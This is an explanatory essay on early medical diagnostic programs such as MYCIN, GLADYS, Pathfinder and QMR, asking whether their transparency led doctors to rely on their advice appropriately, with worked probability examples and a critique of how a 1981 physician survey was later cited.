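# Did transparent Bayesian and rule-based diagnostic systems earn appropriate trust from doctors?

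## How the systems reasoned and what appropriate trust means

In computer-aided diagnosis, a program uses a patient's symptoms, signs and test results to work out which diseases the patient may have. Medical researchers began building such programs around 1960, and many of the best-known ones from the next three decades worked in steps that a doctor could check with pencil and paper. Some multiplied probabilities calculated from the records of earlier patients, while others linked if-then rules that specialists had helped to write. The builders expected that doctors who could see how a program had reached its advice would follow it when it was good and overrule it when it was bad. Surveys, hospital trials and laboratory experiments have since tested parts of that expectation. The results also matter outside medicine, because much current AI policy assumes that people will oversee a system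 well if they can interpret it.

A Bayesian diagnostic system computes the probability of each disease from the patient's findings using Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A rule-based system reaches its conclusions by chaining if-then rules. Doctors could inspect different things in each kind of system, but both kinds had faults that inspection could not reveal.

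### Naive Bayes and the weighing of findings

Using Bayes' theorem requires knowing how likely each disease is before the doctor examines the patient, and how often each combination of findings occurs in each disease. Twenty yes-or-no findings can combine in more than a million ways, and no hospital has seen enough patients to measure how often each one occurs. Naive Bayes, the simplest Bayesian method, avoids this problem by assuming that, among patients with the same disease, findings are independent of one another. For example, it assumes that appendicitis patients with a fever are no more likely to have vomited than those without one. Twenty findings then need only twenty numbers for each disease. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, credit Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted with proposing the model for medicine in 1959. They point out that it also assumes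 the patient has exactly one disease, and that this disease is on the program's list.

The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built the most thoroughly tested program of this kind, which diagnosed more accurately than senior clinicians in its first trial. Hasman describes in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* how the program took in the patient's history and physical examination and divided the probability among seven common causes of acute abdominal pain. Its probabilities came from real patients, and it performed significantly worse when the team substituted clinicians' estimates.

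A single case, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic. Suppose that one in four patients who arrive with acute abdominal pain has appendicitis, so that the prior odds are 1 to 3. The doctor records three findings. Rebound tenderness, a stab of pain when the examining hand lets go, is four times as common in patients with appendicitis as in the others; that ratio of 4 is its likelihood ratio. Guarding, an involuntary tensing of the abdominal muscles, has a likelihood ratio of 3. A normal appetite is half as common in appendicitis as in other patients, so its likelihood ratio is 0.5. Under naive Bayes the program simply multiplies:

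posterior odds = 1/3 × 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 2/3, or 0.67. The prior matters as much as any finding. In a general practice where only one such patient in 31 has appendicitis (prior odds of 1 to 30), the same three findings would give odds of 0.2 and a probability of 0.17. Hasman lists differences in referral between hospitals, which change the prior odds, among the problems of moving the Leeds program to new sites.

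Few doctors multiply likelihood ratios in their heads. Taking the logarithm of each ratio, called its weight of evidence, turns the product into a sum, which most doctors can do. The table below uses natural logarithms, multiplied by 100 and rounded to whole numbers.

| | Likelihood ratio | For appendicitis | Against appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (odds of 1 to 3) | | | 110 |
| Rebound tenderness | 4 | 139 | |
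| Guarding | 3 | 110 | |
| Normal appetite | 0.5 | | 69 |
| Total | | 249 | 179 |

The balance is 70 points in favour, which converts back to odds of 2 and a probability of 0.67. GLADYS, the Glasgow dyspepsia system, showed doctors its conclusions in this form, with the evidence for a disease on one side and the evidence against it on the other. In *Evaluation of a statistical diagnostic system (GLADYS)*, Knill-Jones, Crean and colleagues (1988) describe it as the product of a long collaboration on dyspepsia, their broad term for non-acute gastrointestinal symptoms. The same approach also worked on a small scale. In *Taking a calculated risk*, Spiegelhalter, Crean and colleagues (1987) derived an index for the chance of an ulcer from 14 simple questions.

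A display of this kind helps a doctor understand a case. *The Logical Analysis of Clinical Medicine, Part One* (Card, 1975), a film for postgraduate doctors, followed a 45-year-old man with painless jaundice as a program took in his findings one at a time. The probability of cancer rose over the first few findings, then the trend reversed when the program took in his use of the sedative Librium. Drug-induced jaundice, the correct diagnosis, ended at a probability of 0.985, or 66 to 1 on, with cancer at 250 to 1 against. A doctor watching the graph could see that the diagnosis depended almost entirely on the drug history, and would know to ask the patient about it again.

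For the patient with abdominal pain, guarding may add nothing once the doctor has found rebound tenderness, since both signs can come from the same inflamed lining of the abdomen. If so, the second likelihood ratio should be 1, and the correct odds are 1/3 × 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2/3, a probability of 0.40. By counting the same evidence twice, the program has moved the patient from probably not having appendicitis to probably having it. Each line of the table is still true, because guarding on its own is three times as common in appendicitis. The mistake is in combining the lines, and to catch it a doctor would have to know how often the two signs occur together in patients with and without the disease, which the table does not show.

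The builders knew about this weakness. Card called it the most obvious one but thought the method was robust despite it. Heckerman and colleagues were more worried. They cite a group that found a naive Bayes program became significantly less accurate as the number of findings grew, and traced the loss to findings that were not independent. A doctor could check every weight in such a program and still miss this problem.

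### MYCIN's rules, and the commands WHY and HOW

Rule-based systems grew partly out of dissatisfaction with naive Bayes. The most influential was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It never entered routine clinical use, but in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (2002), Lacave and Díez judged that most expert systems of the time gave worse explanations than MYCIN had.

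MYCIN's medical knowledge was a set of several hundred rules. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print one of them in the programming language LISP and in English. Under this rule, if an organism is negative on the Gram stain (a laboratory dye test) and spherical, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the genus *Neisseria*. The program could translate such rules into English automatically because they were all built from a stock of 60 basic expressions. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that drew conclusions about identity and tried each in turn. When a rule depended on something unknown, MYCIN made finding it a new goal with rules of its own, or put a question on the screen if the fact had to come from the doctor.

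The 0.8 in the *Neisseria* rule is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how far the "if" part of a rule should raise or lower belief in the "then" part. Experts supplied these numbers; *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999), a commentary on the method, mentions a scale of 1 to 10 for eliciting them. When the program was only half sure of a rule's conditions, it scaled the rule down, so that a rule of strength 0.8 contributed 0.4. When two rules supported the same conclusion, the second closed part of the remaining gap to certainty. Contributions of 0.6 and 0.4 combine as

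0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76

A doctor could interrupt MYCIN at any question. Scott and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which the program asks whether the patient caught an infection in hospital and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is working on, separating the conditions already established (a Gram-negative, rod-shaped organism that can live with or without oxygen) from the one still open. Under this rule, if those conditions hold and the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. A second WHY displays the higher-level rule that uses the organism's family to determine its identity. The doctor then types HOW to see how MYCIN established particular conditions. For the oxygen condition, MYCIN shows the rule that supports it and the weaker evidence (0.2) for a rival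 conclusion. For the Gram stain, it reports that the doctor supplied that fact in answer to question 11.

According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by MYCIN's developers, the WHY and HOW commands grew out of RULE, a command that Edward Shortliffe had added to help him find errors. RULE displayed the current rule in LISP, and the group realised that an English version would partly justify MYCIN's question to a physician. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY, added HOW, and had the program keep a tree of all the goals it had pursued and the rules it had tried. Because WHY and HOW read from that record, they gave what researchers now call a faithful explanation, one that describes the calculation that produced the advice.

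An explanation could faithfully report MYCIN's reasoning without showing whether its advice was sound, as William Clancey found when he tried to teach medical students with the program's rules. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. As Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the drug settles in developing bone and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the program didn't contain this reason. A doctor who typed WHY saw only the rule. This matters most for unusual patients, because a doctor who doesn't know the reason for the rule can't judge when a life-threatening infection justifies breaking it. Clancey also found that MYCIN often asked questions in the order its developers had typed in the rules, so a physician could not safely infer a diagnostic strategy from that order.

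MYCIN's certainty factors also hid the independence assumption that its designers had hoped to escape. Heckerman showed that a positive certainty factor can be read as a likelihood ratio, with a ratio of λ becoming a certainty factor of (λ − 1)/λ. A factor of 0.6 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and 0.4 to one of about 1.67. Multiplying these ratios, as naive Bayes does by assuming independence, gives 4.17, which converts back to 0.76, the same answer as MYCIN's formula. Heckerman and colleagues wrote that such alternatives to naive Bayes "merely obscured the assumptions", and that with more than two competing diseases the hidden assumptions are stronger than those of naive Bayes. In their formal comparison on lymph-node diseases, naive Bayes agreed with the expert more often than certainty factors did. The double-counting that a GLADYS table could conceal was equally possible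 in MYCIN, and the WHY and HOW commands would have listed the rules involved without revealing the problem.

### Bayesian networks

During the 1980s researchers developed the Bayesian network, a practical way to limit the independence assumption to cases where it was harmless. Lacave and Díez define a Bayesian network as a graph of variables joined by arrows, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. A missing arrow represents an independence that the builder is willing to assume.

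Heckerman and colleagues give a medical example that fits in four variables. Peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, can follow from appendicitis or from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, and a ruptured ectopic pregnancy also tends to cause vaginal bleeding:

appendicitis → peritonitis ← ruptured ectopic pregnancy → vaginal bleeding

In an invented example of the graph, 20% of women with acute abdominal pain have appendicitis and 5%, independently, have a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. Peritonitis develops in 50% of women with appendicitis alone, 50% of those with a ruptured ectopic pregnancy alone, 75% of those with both, and 2% of those with neither. Bleeding occurs in 80% of women with a ruptured ectopic pregnancy and 4% of the rest. These eight numbers determine the probability of every combination of the four variables, whereas a full table would need fifteen.

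If the doctor finds peritonitis, the probability of appendicitis rises from 0.20 to 0.74. If the doctor then learns that the patient is bleeding, it falls to 0.37, because an ectopic pregnancy can now account for the peritonitis. Researchers call this pattern explaining away. If nobody has yet examined the patient for peritonitis, bleeding leaves the probability of appendicitis at 0.20. How strongly bleeding counts against appendicitis therefore depends on what else the doctor knows, and a for-and-against table with one weight per finding cannot represent that. A MYCIN-style rule such as "if peritonitis, then appendicitis, 0.7" cannot represent it either, because it raises belief in appendicitis by the same amount whatever caused the peritonitis.

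Heckerman and Shortliffe conclude in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors, which Shortliffe had helped invent. Accuracy also improved in practice. Pathfinder, a program for pathologists who examine lymph nodes under the microscope, began as a rule-based system, then used naive Bayes, and finally became a network that covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features. In a formal evaluation, the last version diagnosed at least as accurately as the expert whose knowledge it contained. But it also held more than 14,000 probabilities, which no pathologist was going to check while examining a slide.

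### Three things called transparency

Transparency means that a user can inspect how a system reached its output. The term covers three different things, and a program can have one without the others. Much of this distinction comes from Lacave and Díez, who separate explanation of the model (the stored knowledge) from explanation of the reasoning (what the program did with that knowledge).

A model is readable if a person can examine its stored knowledge before it is used on any patient, whether that knowledge is likelihood ratios, rules, or a graph and its probability tables. An expert can check it for errors, as Clancey did with MYCIN's rules. The arrows of a small network are easy to follow, but Lacave and Díez observe that a graph becomes harder to read as it grows. They class displaying the graph as mere description, which does not help the user understand what the model implies.

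A traceable calculation lets somebody follow every step from a patient's findings to that patient's result. Naive Bayes is easy to trace because the whole computation fits in the table above. MYCIN's record of goals and rules is also traceable, though a long consultation produces a long record. A Bayesian network is harder to follow. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) describes a general procedure that computes exact probabilities for an individual case by passing numbers through the graph. Each step is ordinary arithmetic that an auditor with enough time could repeat, but the intermediate numbers mean little to a clinician.

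Doctors on a ward mostly see the third thing, an explanation of why the program gave its advice in one case. In naive Bayes, the explanation can be the complete calculation. In a large network it has to be a selection, made by a second piece of software. INSITE did this for networks around 1990 by picking out the findings that had changed the result most. Pathfinder drew a bar chart to justify its choice of the next feature to examine. For each possible appearance of a certain type of cell, the chart showed how far that observation would shift the balance between the two leading diagnoses, along with the cost of looking. A pathologist could take it in at a glance. But selection makes an explanation less faithful to the calculation. Šutovský (2013), in *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks*, points out that because findings interact, a method would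 in principle have to check every combination of them to establish which ones mattered. That isn't feasible, so the methods use shortcuts. An explanation of a network's advice may therefore leave out the interaction that made the network more accurate than a simple table.

Claims that a program was "transparent" often mix these meanings. A hospital might reasonably approve a system because specialists have read its model, while the doctor who uses it sees only five lines of text. The clarity of that text is little evidence of the model's quality, and even if the model has been checked well, the text may not alert the doctor to a patient whom the model does not fit.

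### Trust, reliance and the two-by-two table

Trust is a user's belief that a system will help, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the system's advice, and researchers can measure it only by observing behaviour. The two can differ. A consultant may praise a program but never use it, and a tired junior doctor may act on advice he doubts. MYCIN's developers predicted in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that users who find a system's reasoning reasonable on test cases "will be more likely to trust its conclusions on new cases". They may well be right, but they were predicting more acceptance, which is an improvement only in cases where the advice is sound.

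Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, often because of automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking. Disuse means rejecting, or not consulting, a system whose advice would have helped.

Suppose two doctors, A and B, each consult a program on the same 100 patients. The program diagnoses 70 of them correctly and 30 incorrectly.

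| | Advice right (70 cases) | Advice wrong (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts | Appropriate reliance: A 63, B 63 | Over-reliance: A 24, B 6 |
| Doctor rejects | Disuse: A 7, B 7 | Appropriate rejection: A 6, B 24 |

Both doctors accept 90% of the good advice, but doctor A also accepts 80% of the bad advice, while doctor B accepts only 20% of it. Counting good advice accepted and bad advice rejected, A responds appropriately in 69 of 100 cases and B in 87. A doctor who accepted everything without reading the explanations would have been right to do so in the 70 cases where the advice was good, which is slightly better than A's result.

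The measures that are easiest for hospitals to collect don't capture this difference. The usage rate, the share of eligible cases in which a doctor consults the system, is 100% for both. Both might rate their satisfaction with the program at four out of five, and A might well rate it higher, having disagreed with it less. A accepted 87 recommendations and B 69, so an evaluator who took acceptance as a sign of success would prefer A, who followed four times as many wrong recommendations. To distinguish the two doctors, evaluators have to establish which advice was correct and report acceptance of correct and incorrect advice separately.

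Filling in the table for real patients is harder than the example suggests. The correct diagnosis may emerge only at operation, or never. A doctor who had already settled on appendicitis before the program suggested it has agreed with the advice without relying on it, so a careful study records the doctor's opinion both before and after the advice. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may also replace it with another wrong one. Bayesian programs add a further difficulty because they give probabilities, and evaluators usually treat the most probable disease as the advice. Even if the probabilities are accurate, that disease will be the wrong diagnosis in about a third of the cases where the program gives it 0.67, and a doctor cannot identify those cases by inspecting the table of weights.

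An explanation can turn doctor A into doctor B only if it looks different to a doctor when the advice is wrong. Some errors are visible in this way. If a nurse has entered a normal appetite for a patient who has not eaten in two days, the doctor can see that line in the table and strike it out. Other errors, such as the double-counted sign, don't show in the explanation. It is even harder to spot an error when the patient's disease is missing from the program's list. Naive Bayes divides all the probability among the diseases on the list, so one of them may look likely, with a column of true findings in its favour, and only a doctor who has independently thought of the missing disease has grounds to object.

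## Why designers expected explanation to earn the right trust

The Stanford researchers who built MYCIN modelled their "consultation systems" on the way hospital doctors consult specialists. A doctor who is unsure how to treat an infection can ask a specialist, who gives an opinion and the reasons for it. The doctor learns something and still decides what to do. Because doctors accepted human consultants' advice on these terms, the researchers reasoned that they would accept a program's advice if it came with reasons and left them the decision.

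The argument was also legal and moral. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, physicians need to understand a recommendation well enough to take responsibility for acting on it, because they answer for the consequences. In *Anticipating the Second Decade* (1984), Shortliffe and Clancey wrote that a program that can explain its reasoning lets the user decide whether to follow its recommendations. On this view, an explanation makes good advice acceptable to doctors and also helps them refuse bad advice.

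The second of these benefits received much less attention than the first. In 1973, G. Anthony Gorry, who had worked on a program for kidney failure at MIT, published an essay that greatly influenced MYCIN's developers at Stanford. MYCIN already had a rudimentary explanation command by then. Gorry wanted a program to set out its facts and deductions so that specialists working to improve it could find and correct errors. MYCIN's developers extended this requirement to the ordinary doctors who would one day consult such a program, a step they recalled as "immediately intuitive". They later treated a survey of physicians as confirmation, though a survey could show only that doctors wanted explanations.

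Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (1982), say that good explanations help builders find errors, assure users that the reasoning is logical, teach users what they don't know, and "may persuade users that unexpected advice is appropriate". Persuasion is valuable when the program is right and the doctor is wrong, but a mistaken program can also give unexpected advice, and a persuasive explanation could then talk the doctor out of a correct opinion. The designers relied on the doctor's own judgement to tell these situations apart.

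Statisticians made a similar case for Bayesian programs. AI researchers had complained that these programs produced a number but could not explain it. David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones replied in a 1984 paper presented to the Royal Statistical Society, *Statistical and Knowledge-based Approaches to Clinical Decision-support Systems*. They argued that a statistical program could justify its conclusion by listing the weights of evidence for and against it, as GLADYS did for dyspepsia. A doctor could then see how much each symptom had contributed and compare that with clinical experience.

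### Five conditions for catching a mistake

For an explanation to help a doctor reject wrong advice, five things have to happen. The doctor must open the explanation and understand it. It must look different from the explanation that would have come with sound advice. The doctor must know enough medicine to notice the difference, and must then act on it by overruling the program. Suppose that each of these happens 80% of the time, given that the ones before it have happened. The whole chain then holds with probability

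0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

Explanation would lead the doctor to reject about 10 of 30 wrong recommendations. Making one link perfect, for instance by putting the explanation on the screen so that every doctor sees it, raises the share rejected only to 41%. To catch 80% of the mistakes, each link would have to work about 96% of the time. The 80% success rate assumed for each link is invented, and doctors also reject bad advice for other reasons, such as having already reached a different diagnosis. Still, an explanation that works fairly well at every stage can miss most errors. It is much easier for an explanation to get good advice accepted, since a few lines of plausible reasoning may reassure a doctor who only skims them.

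There were early signs that doctors might not look at explanations. MYCIN's WHY command could combine several rules into one summary if the user added a number for the level of detail, but Wallis and Shortliffe report that users seldom did. Stronger evidence comes from a simpler kind of program, which reminded doctors of problems in their patients' records that might need action. Miller (2002), in *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, quotes the results of a 1980 study by Clement McDonald and colleagues. The reminders significantly increased how often doctors responded to these problems. Adding references to the medical literature made no significant difference, and the doctors read none of the cited articles, although the researchers kept reprints at hand.

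### Missing reasons in the rules

In a 1983 critique of MYCIN, William Clancey pointed out that, as with the tetracycline rule, the program could display its rules but not the medical reasons behind them, which he called support knowledge. A specialist who already knows the reasons needs only a reminder of the rule, but to a student or a doctor working outside his own field, the explanation looks the same whether or not the advice suits the patient.

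The gap could also lead a doctor to reject good advice. For a bloodstream infection with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, MYCIN's first choice was a pair of antibiotics, such as carbenicillin with gentamicin. The two drugs work better together than their separate effects would suggest, but as Wallis and Shortliffe point out, the rule did not include this. A doctor who asked why MYCIN recommended the pair would find no reason for the second drug, and might sensibly leave it out to spare the patient its side effects.

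Wallis and Shortliffe responded with a prototype that stored chains of cause and effect. In one chain, hormone from an overactive parathyroid gland sets off a series of changes in bone cells, the bone breaks down, calcium rises in the blood and then in the urine, and kidney stones form. The builders scored every step for complexity and for importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. A user at level 3 who asked how the gland causes stones learned only that it raises calcium in the blood, which leads to stones. If the user asked for more detail, the program added the bone breakdown and the calcium in the urine. It left out the changes in bone cells unless the user claimed more expertise, because those steps scored high for complexity and low for importance.

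Combining several steps into one made explanations easier to understand but less useful for checking the program's reasoning. A doctor cannot see a mistake in a step the program leaves out, and the people who know least get the shortest explanations. The builders also supplied the reasons, and a stored justification for a rule can be correct even when the rule is wrong for a particular patient.

Another of the prototype's explanations did give the doctor something to check. An earlier version of the paper, *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (1981), includes a rule that treats bilirubin, a breakdown product of blood, in the fluid around a fetus as evidence that the fetus's red blood cells are being destroyed. When asked why, the program explains how bilirubin passes from the fetus's blood into the fluid. It adds that reasoning back from bilirubin in the fluid to the fetus's blood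 is less certain, because the mother's blood may have entered the fluid after an injury or an earlier amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws off some of the fluid with a needle. The doctor can ask the patient about both, and a recent amniocentesis would be a specific reason to doubt the program's conclusion.

### Explaining probabilities

Some researchers doubted that doctors could follow a Bayesian program's reasoning. Psychologists had shown that people reason poorly with probabilities, whereas rule-based systems imitated experts and so ought to feel familiar. In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, first presented in 1990, Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) posed the problem as a choice "between the unreliable and the inexplicable". They noted surprisingly little evidence that certainty factors described human reasoning any better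 than probabilities did. A program that successfully imitated people would also reproduce their errors.

To study how people reason about uncertainty, Henrion and Druzdzel asked volunteers to think aloud about small puzzles. In one, Harry starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, which could mean a cold or an allergy to a cat. He sees small paw prints on the furniture, and then hears a small dog barking in the next room. Most volunteers judged that a cold was about as likely as not after the sneeze, less likely after the paw prints, and more likely again after the bark. The network for this puzzle, with the probabilities Henrion and Druzdzel give, produces the same pattern, with the chance of a cold at 0.52 after the sneeze, 0.27 after the paw prints and 0.45 after the bark. The volunteers rarely used numbers, but their judgements followed the pattern of explaining away, in which evidence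 for one cause makes another less likely.

Henrion and Druzdzel based two styles of explanation on what they had heard. One follows the evidence through the network and states only whether each finding makes the next event more or less likely. For example, the bark makes a dog more likely, and a dog would explain the paw prints. A cat is then less likely, and so is an allergy, which leaves a cold as the better explanation of the sneeze. The other style compares a few complete stories, such as "Harry has a cold and there is no cat". Their program could also turn probabilities into phrases like "very unlikely", with the numbers alongside for those who wanted them. They included the numbers partly because people disagree about what such phrases mean. They remark that nuclear safety engineers and physicians mean quite different things by "uncommon".

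Both styles make a network easier to follow, but they leave out details that may contain an error. If a program gives two overlapping signs too much weight, an explanation that gives only directions cannot reveal the mistake, because each sign does point towards the disease. Henrion and Druzdzel warned that people who reason by comparing stories can go badly wrong if they miss one that is likely, and a program that displays only a few stories may encourage this mistake.

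### The "Greek Oracle" and the doctor as pilot

A third criticism came from Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie, who had worked at the University of Pittsburgh. Miller had helped to build INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for general internal medicine, and the two had developed its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR). Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, blamed the limited acceptance of diagnostic programs partly on an overambitious idea of what the programs were for. Under the "Greek Oracle" model, the physician supplied the facts of the case, answered the program's questions and waited for its verdict. A better explanation at the end would still leave the doctor contributing little beyond the data.

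The model was also slow. Miller (2010) estimates in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects* that an INTERNIST-1 analysis typically took 60 to 90 minutes of a clinician's time. The user had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary of about 5,000 findings, type it in and wait for the analysis. The team had also come to realise that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case, and that most needed help with one part of the problem.

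QMR therefore offered tools that answered narrower questions in seconds or minutes. A doctor could look up the findings of a disease, or enter a few findings and see which diseases fitted them. In Miller's example, fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count produced a ranked list of 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart valves at the top. A doctor could also propose a diagnosis and have QMR criticise it. The program listed which of the patient's findings the diagnosis explained, which expected findings were absent, and which expected findings nobody had checked yet. Miller called the clinician the "pilot", and argued that evaluators should test the doctor and the program together instead of the program alone.

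Under the oracle model, the doctor has to find a fault in the argument for the program's diagnosis. With QMR as a critique tool, the doctor commits to a diagnosis first, and the program shows which facts count against it. This protects against the doctor's mistakes more directly than against the program's, but a doctor who has already formed an opinion can at least compare it with the program's diagnosis.

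MYCIN's developers largely accepted the criticism. Shortliffe, in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991), wrote that Miller and Masarie had "correctly observed" that the oracle model wasted physicians' skill at observation and gave them too little control. His group had already begun to move away from that model. In the early 1980s, Curtis Langlotz adapted ONCOCIN, a later Stanford program, to comment on the physician's own treatment plan and explain why it disagreed with any part of it. The program then gave explanations where it and the doctor differed, which is also where one of them was most likely to be wrong.

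The Stanford researchers Shortliffe and Clancey set out seven steps for evaluating a consultation system. Evaluators would check whether doctors needed the system, whether it matched experts, whether doctors found it easy to use, whether they came back to it by choice, whether they followed its advice, whether patients benefited and whether it was worth its cost. Shortliffe and Clancey wrote that most systems had been through only the comparison with experts. None of the steps would have directly tested whether doctors rejected the system's wrong advice, although harm from following it might have shown up in the results for patients.

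### When checking is cheaper than solving

Recent research on AI advice explains more precisely when an explanation should help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of accepting the computer's answer. In five studies, 731 participants tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. People who ignored explanations in other experiments may therefore have reasonably decided that using them was not worth the time.

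*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a review of studies in which AI systems advised people, argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that describing how the system reasoned does not by itself do this. A person can check a proposed route through a maze by tracing it and seeing whether it crosses a wall. Few real decisions can be checked so easily, and the review concludes that for most tasks no method of explanation will make verification easy.

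On this account, INTERNIST-1 was at a disadvantage however good its reasoning was, because a doctor who spent an hour entering a case could often have diagnosed it alone in less time. A doctor can read a naive Bayes table in a minute and catch a wrongly entered finding. But detecting double-counted signs would take a set of patient records and a statistician, and ruling out a disease the program does not cover means redoing the diagnosis from the beginning, which is the work the program was supposed to save.

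## What doctors said they wanted from diagnostic programs

The early builders' main evidence that doctors wanted explanations was a questionnaire. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An analysis of physician attitudes regarding computer-based clinical consultation systems*, asked 146 physicians which medical uses of computers they would accept, what effects they expected, and what a consultation program should be able to do. The article reappeared in 1984 as *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a chapter in a book on MYCIN, and later authors cited it for claims that went well beyond its findings.

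### The Stanford survey

Of the 146 physicians, 85 had registered for a tutorial on medical computing that Stanford held in August 1980. They received the questionnaire about a month before the course. Teach and Shortliffe suspected that doctors who sign up for such a course might not think like their colleagues, so they also surveyed 149 randomly chosen doctors from Stanford's clinical faculty and nearby affiliated practices, of whom 61 (41%) replied. In the combined sample, 46% had no experience with computers, and 22% had extensive experience, including system design.

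The questionnaire had three scales. One listed eight real or imagined uses of computers, from keeping medical records to replacing doctors in areas that lacked them. The average physician accepted 5.5 of the eight, but surgeons, who would be among the main users of a program for abdominal pain, accepted only 4.4. A second scale asked about 17 possible effects of consultation programs. The physicians expected more government control and higher costs, and they expected patients to blame the computer for mistakes. The effect most closely related to over-reliance was that programs would lead to "cookbook medicine" and weaken doctors' judgement. On average the physicians thought this unlikely, though their answers varied widely.

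The third scale, which produced the famous result, listed 15 things a program should do. Respondents rated their agreement with each from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives the physicians' average ratings for 11 of the 15.

| A consultation program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
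| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| learn from its dealings with medical experts | 0.84 |
| show common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
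| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The doctors' top demand was that programs explain their advice. The tutorial group had higher hopes for the technology than the other doctors, but Teach and Shortliffe found no such difference in their demands. Twenty-nine non-physicians who had registered for the course ranked the demands in almost the same order. All the physicians polled came from the area around Stanford's medical center, and Teach and Shortliffe are inconsistent about how much this matters. They concede in a footnote that the results might not hold for the whole country, but write in their recommendations that there is no reason to expect a national survey to come out very differently.

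The questionnaire results don't establish that doctors cared more about explanation than about accuracy. Both statements about accuracy contained the word "never", so doctors who disagreed with them were only accepting that programs, like colleagues, sometimes make mistakes. Those doctors might still have insisted on a program that was right as often as a specialist, but the questionnaire gave them no way to say so. Respondents also rated each item separately, so they never had to choose between a clearer program and a more accurate one.

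The survey didn't ask doctors why they wanted explanations. Some may have wanted to catch the program's mistakes, and others to learn from it or to have something to tell a patient or a court. These motives would all produce the same high rating, but a doctor who reads an explanation to learn from it is not looking for errors.

Teach and Shortliffe's survey is useful to someone deciding what to build because it shows what doctors believed they needed, but it did not measure what they would do with a program's advice. Teach and Shortliffe were therefore making a prediction when they wrote that physicians would reject a program that offered advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. They also recommended that programs justify their advice in terms that were "understandable and persuasive". Here they treated explanation mainly as a way to get advice accepted, as the designers did in their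 own arguments.

Teach and Shortliffe used the tutorial to test whether teaching changed these attitudes. The lecturers were 15 physicians and computer scientists who were developing consultation programs. Half of the participants filled in the questionnaire again at the end. They reported knowing far more about computing, and their average rating across all 15 demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72, though the demands stayed in the same order. They did not accept significantly more uses of computers than before, and their expectations stayed about the same. Teach and Shortliffe took the higher ratings as a sign that physicians were serious about their demands. But the participants had just been taught by people who hoped to build such features, and there was no comparison group to show how much the answers might have changed without the course.

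### From a questionnaire to an "experiment"

Later papers often described the survey as if it had tested doctors' behaviour. Suermondt and Cooper (1992) studied INSITE, the program that explained Bayesian networks, in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*. In their introduction, they correctly report the survey as a finding about the requirements physicians gave. But in their abstract they write that the ability to explain "has been demonstrated to be an important factor" in making programs acceptable for clinical use. Demonstrating that would require giving doctors programs with and without explanations and recording which ones they accepted.

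Lacave and Díez's 2002 review misdescribes the survey's method as well as its result. It says that "an experiment performed at the MYCIN project" showed physicians to be "very reluctant to accept the advice of a machine" when they do not understand how it was obtained. The only part of the study that resembled an experiment compared answers before and after the tutorial, which tested the tutorial's effect. An experiment on reluctance would have given two groups of doctors the same advice, explained it to only one group, and counted how often each group followed it. To test whether doctors relied on the advice appropriately, the experiment would also have had to include some wrong advice.

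In *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (2004), Lacave and Díez repeated the claim about reluctance and added that without explanation users "would not be able to reject a system's recommendation when it is wrong". They cited other papers for this second claim, but a reader could easily assume that the Stanford survey supported both. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a long review of research on explainable AI, correctly lists the survey as a questionnaire on attitudes.

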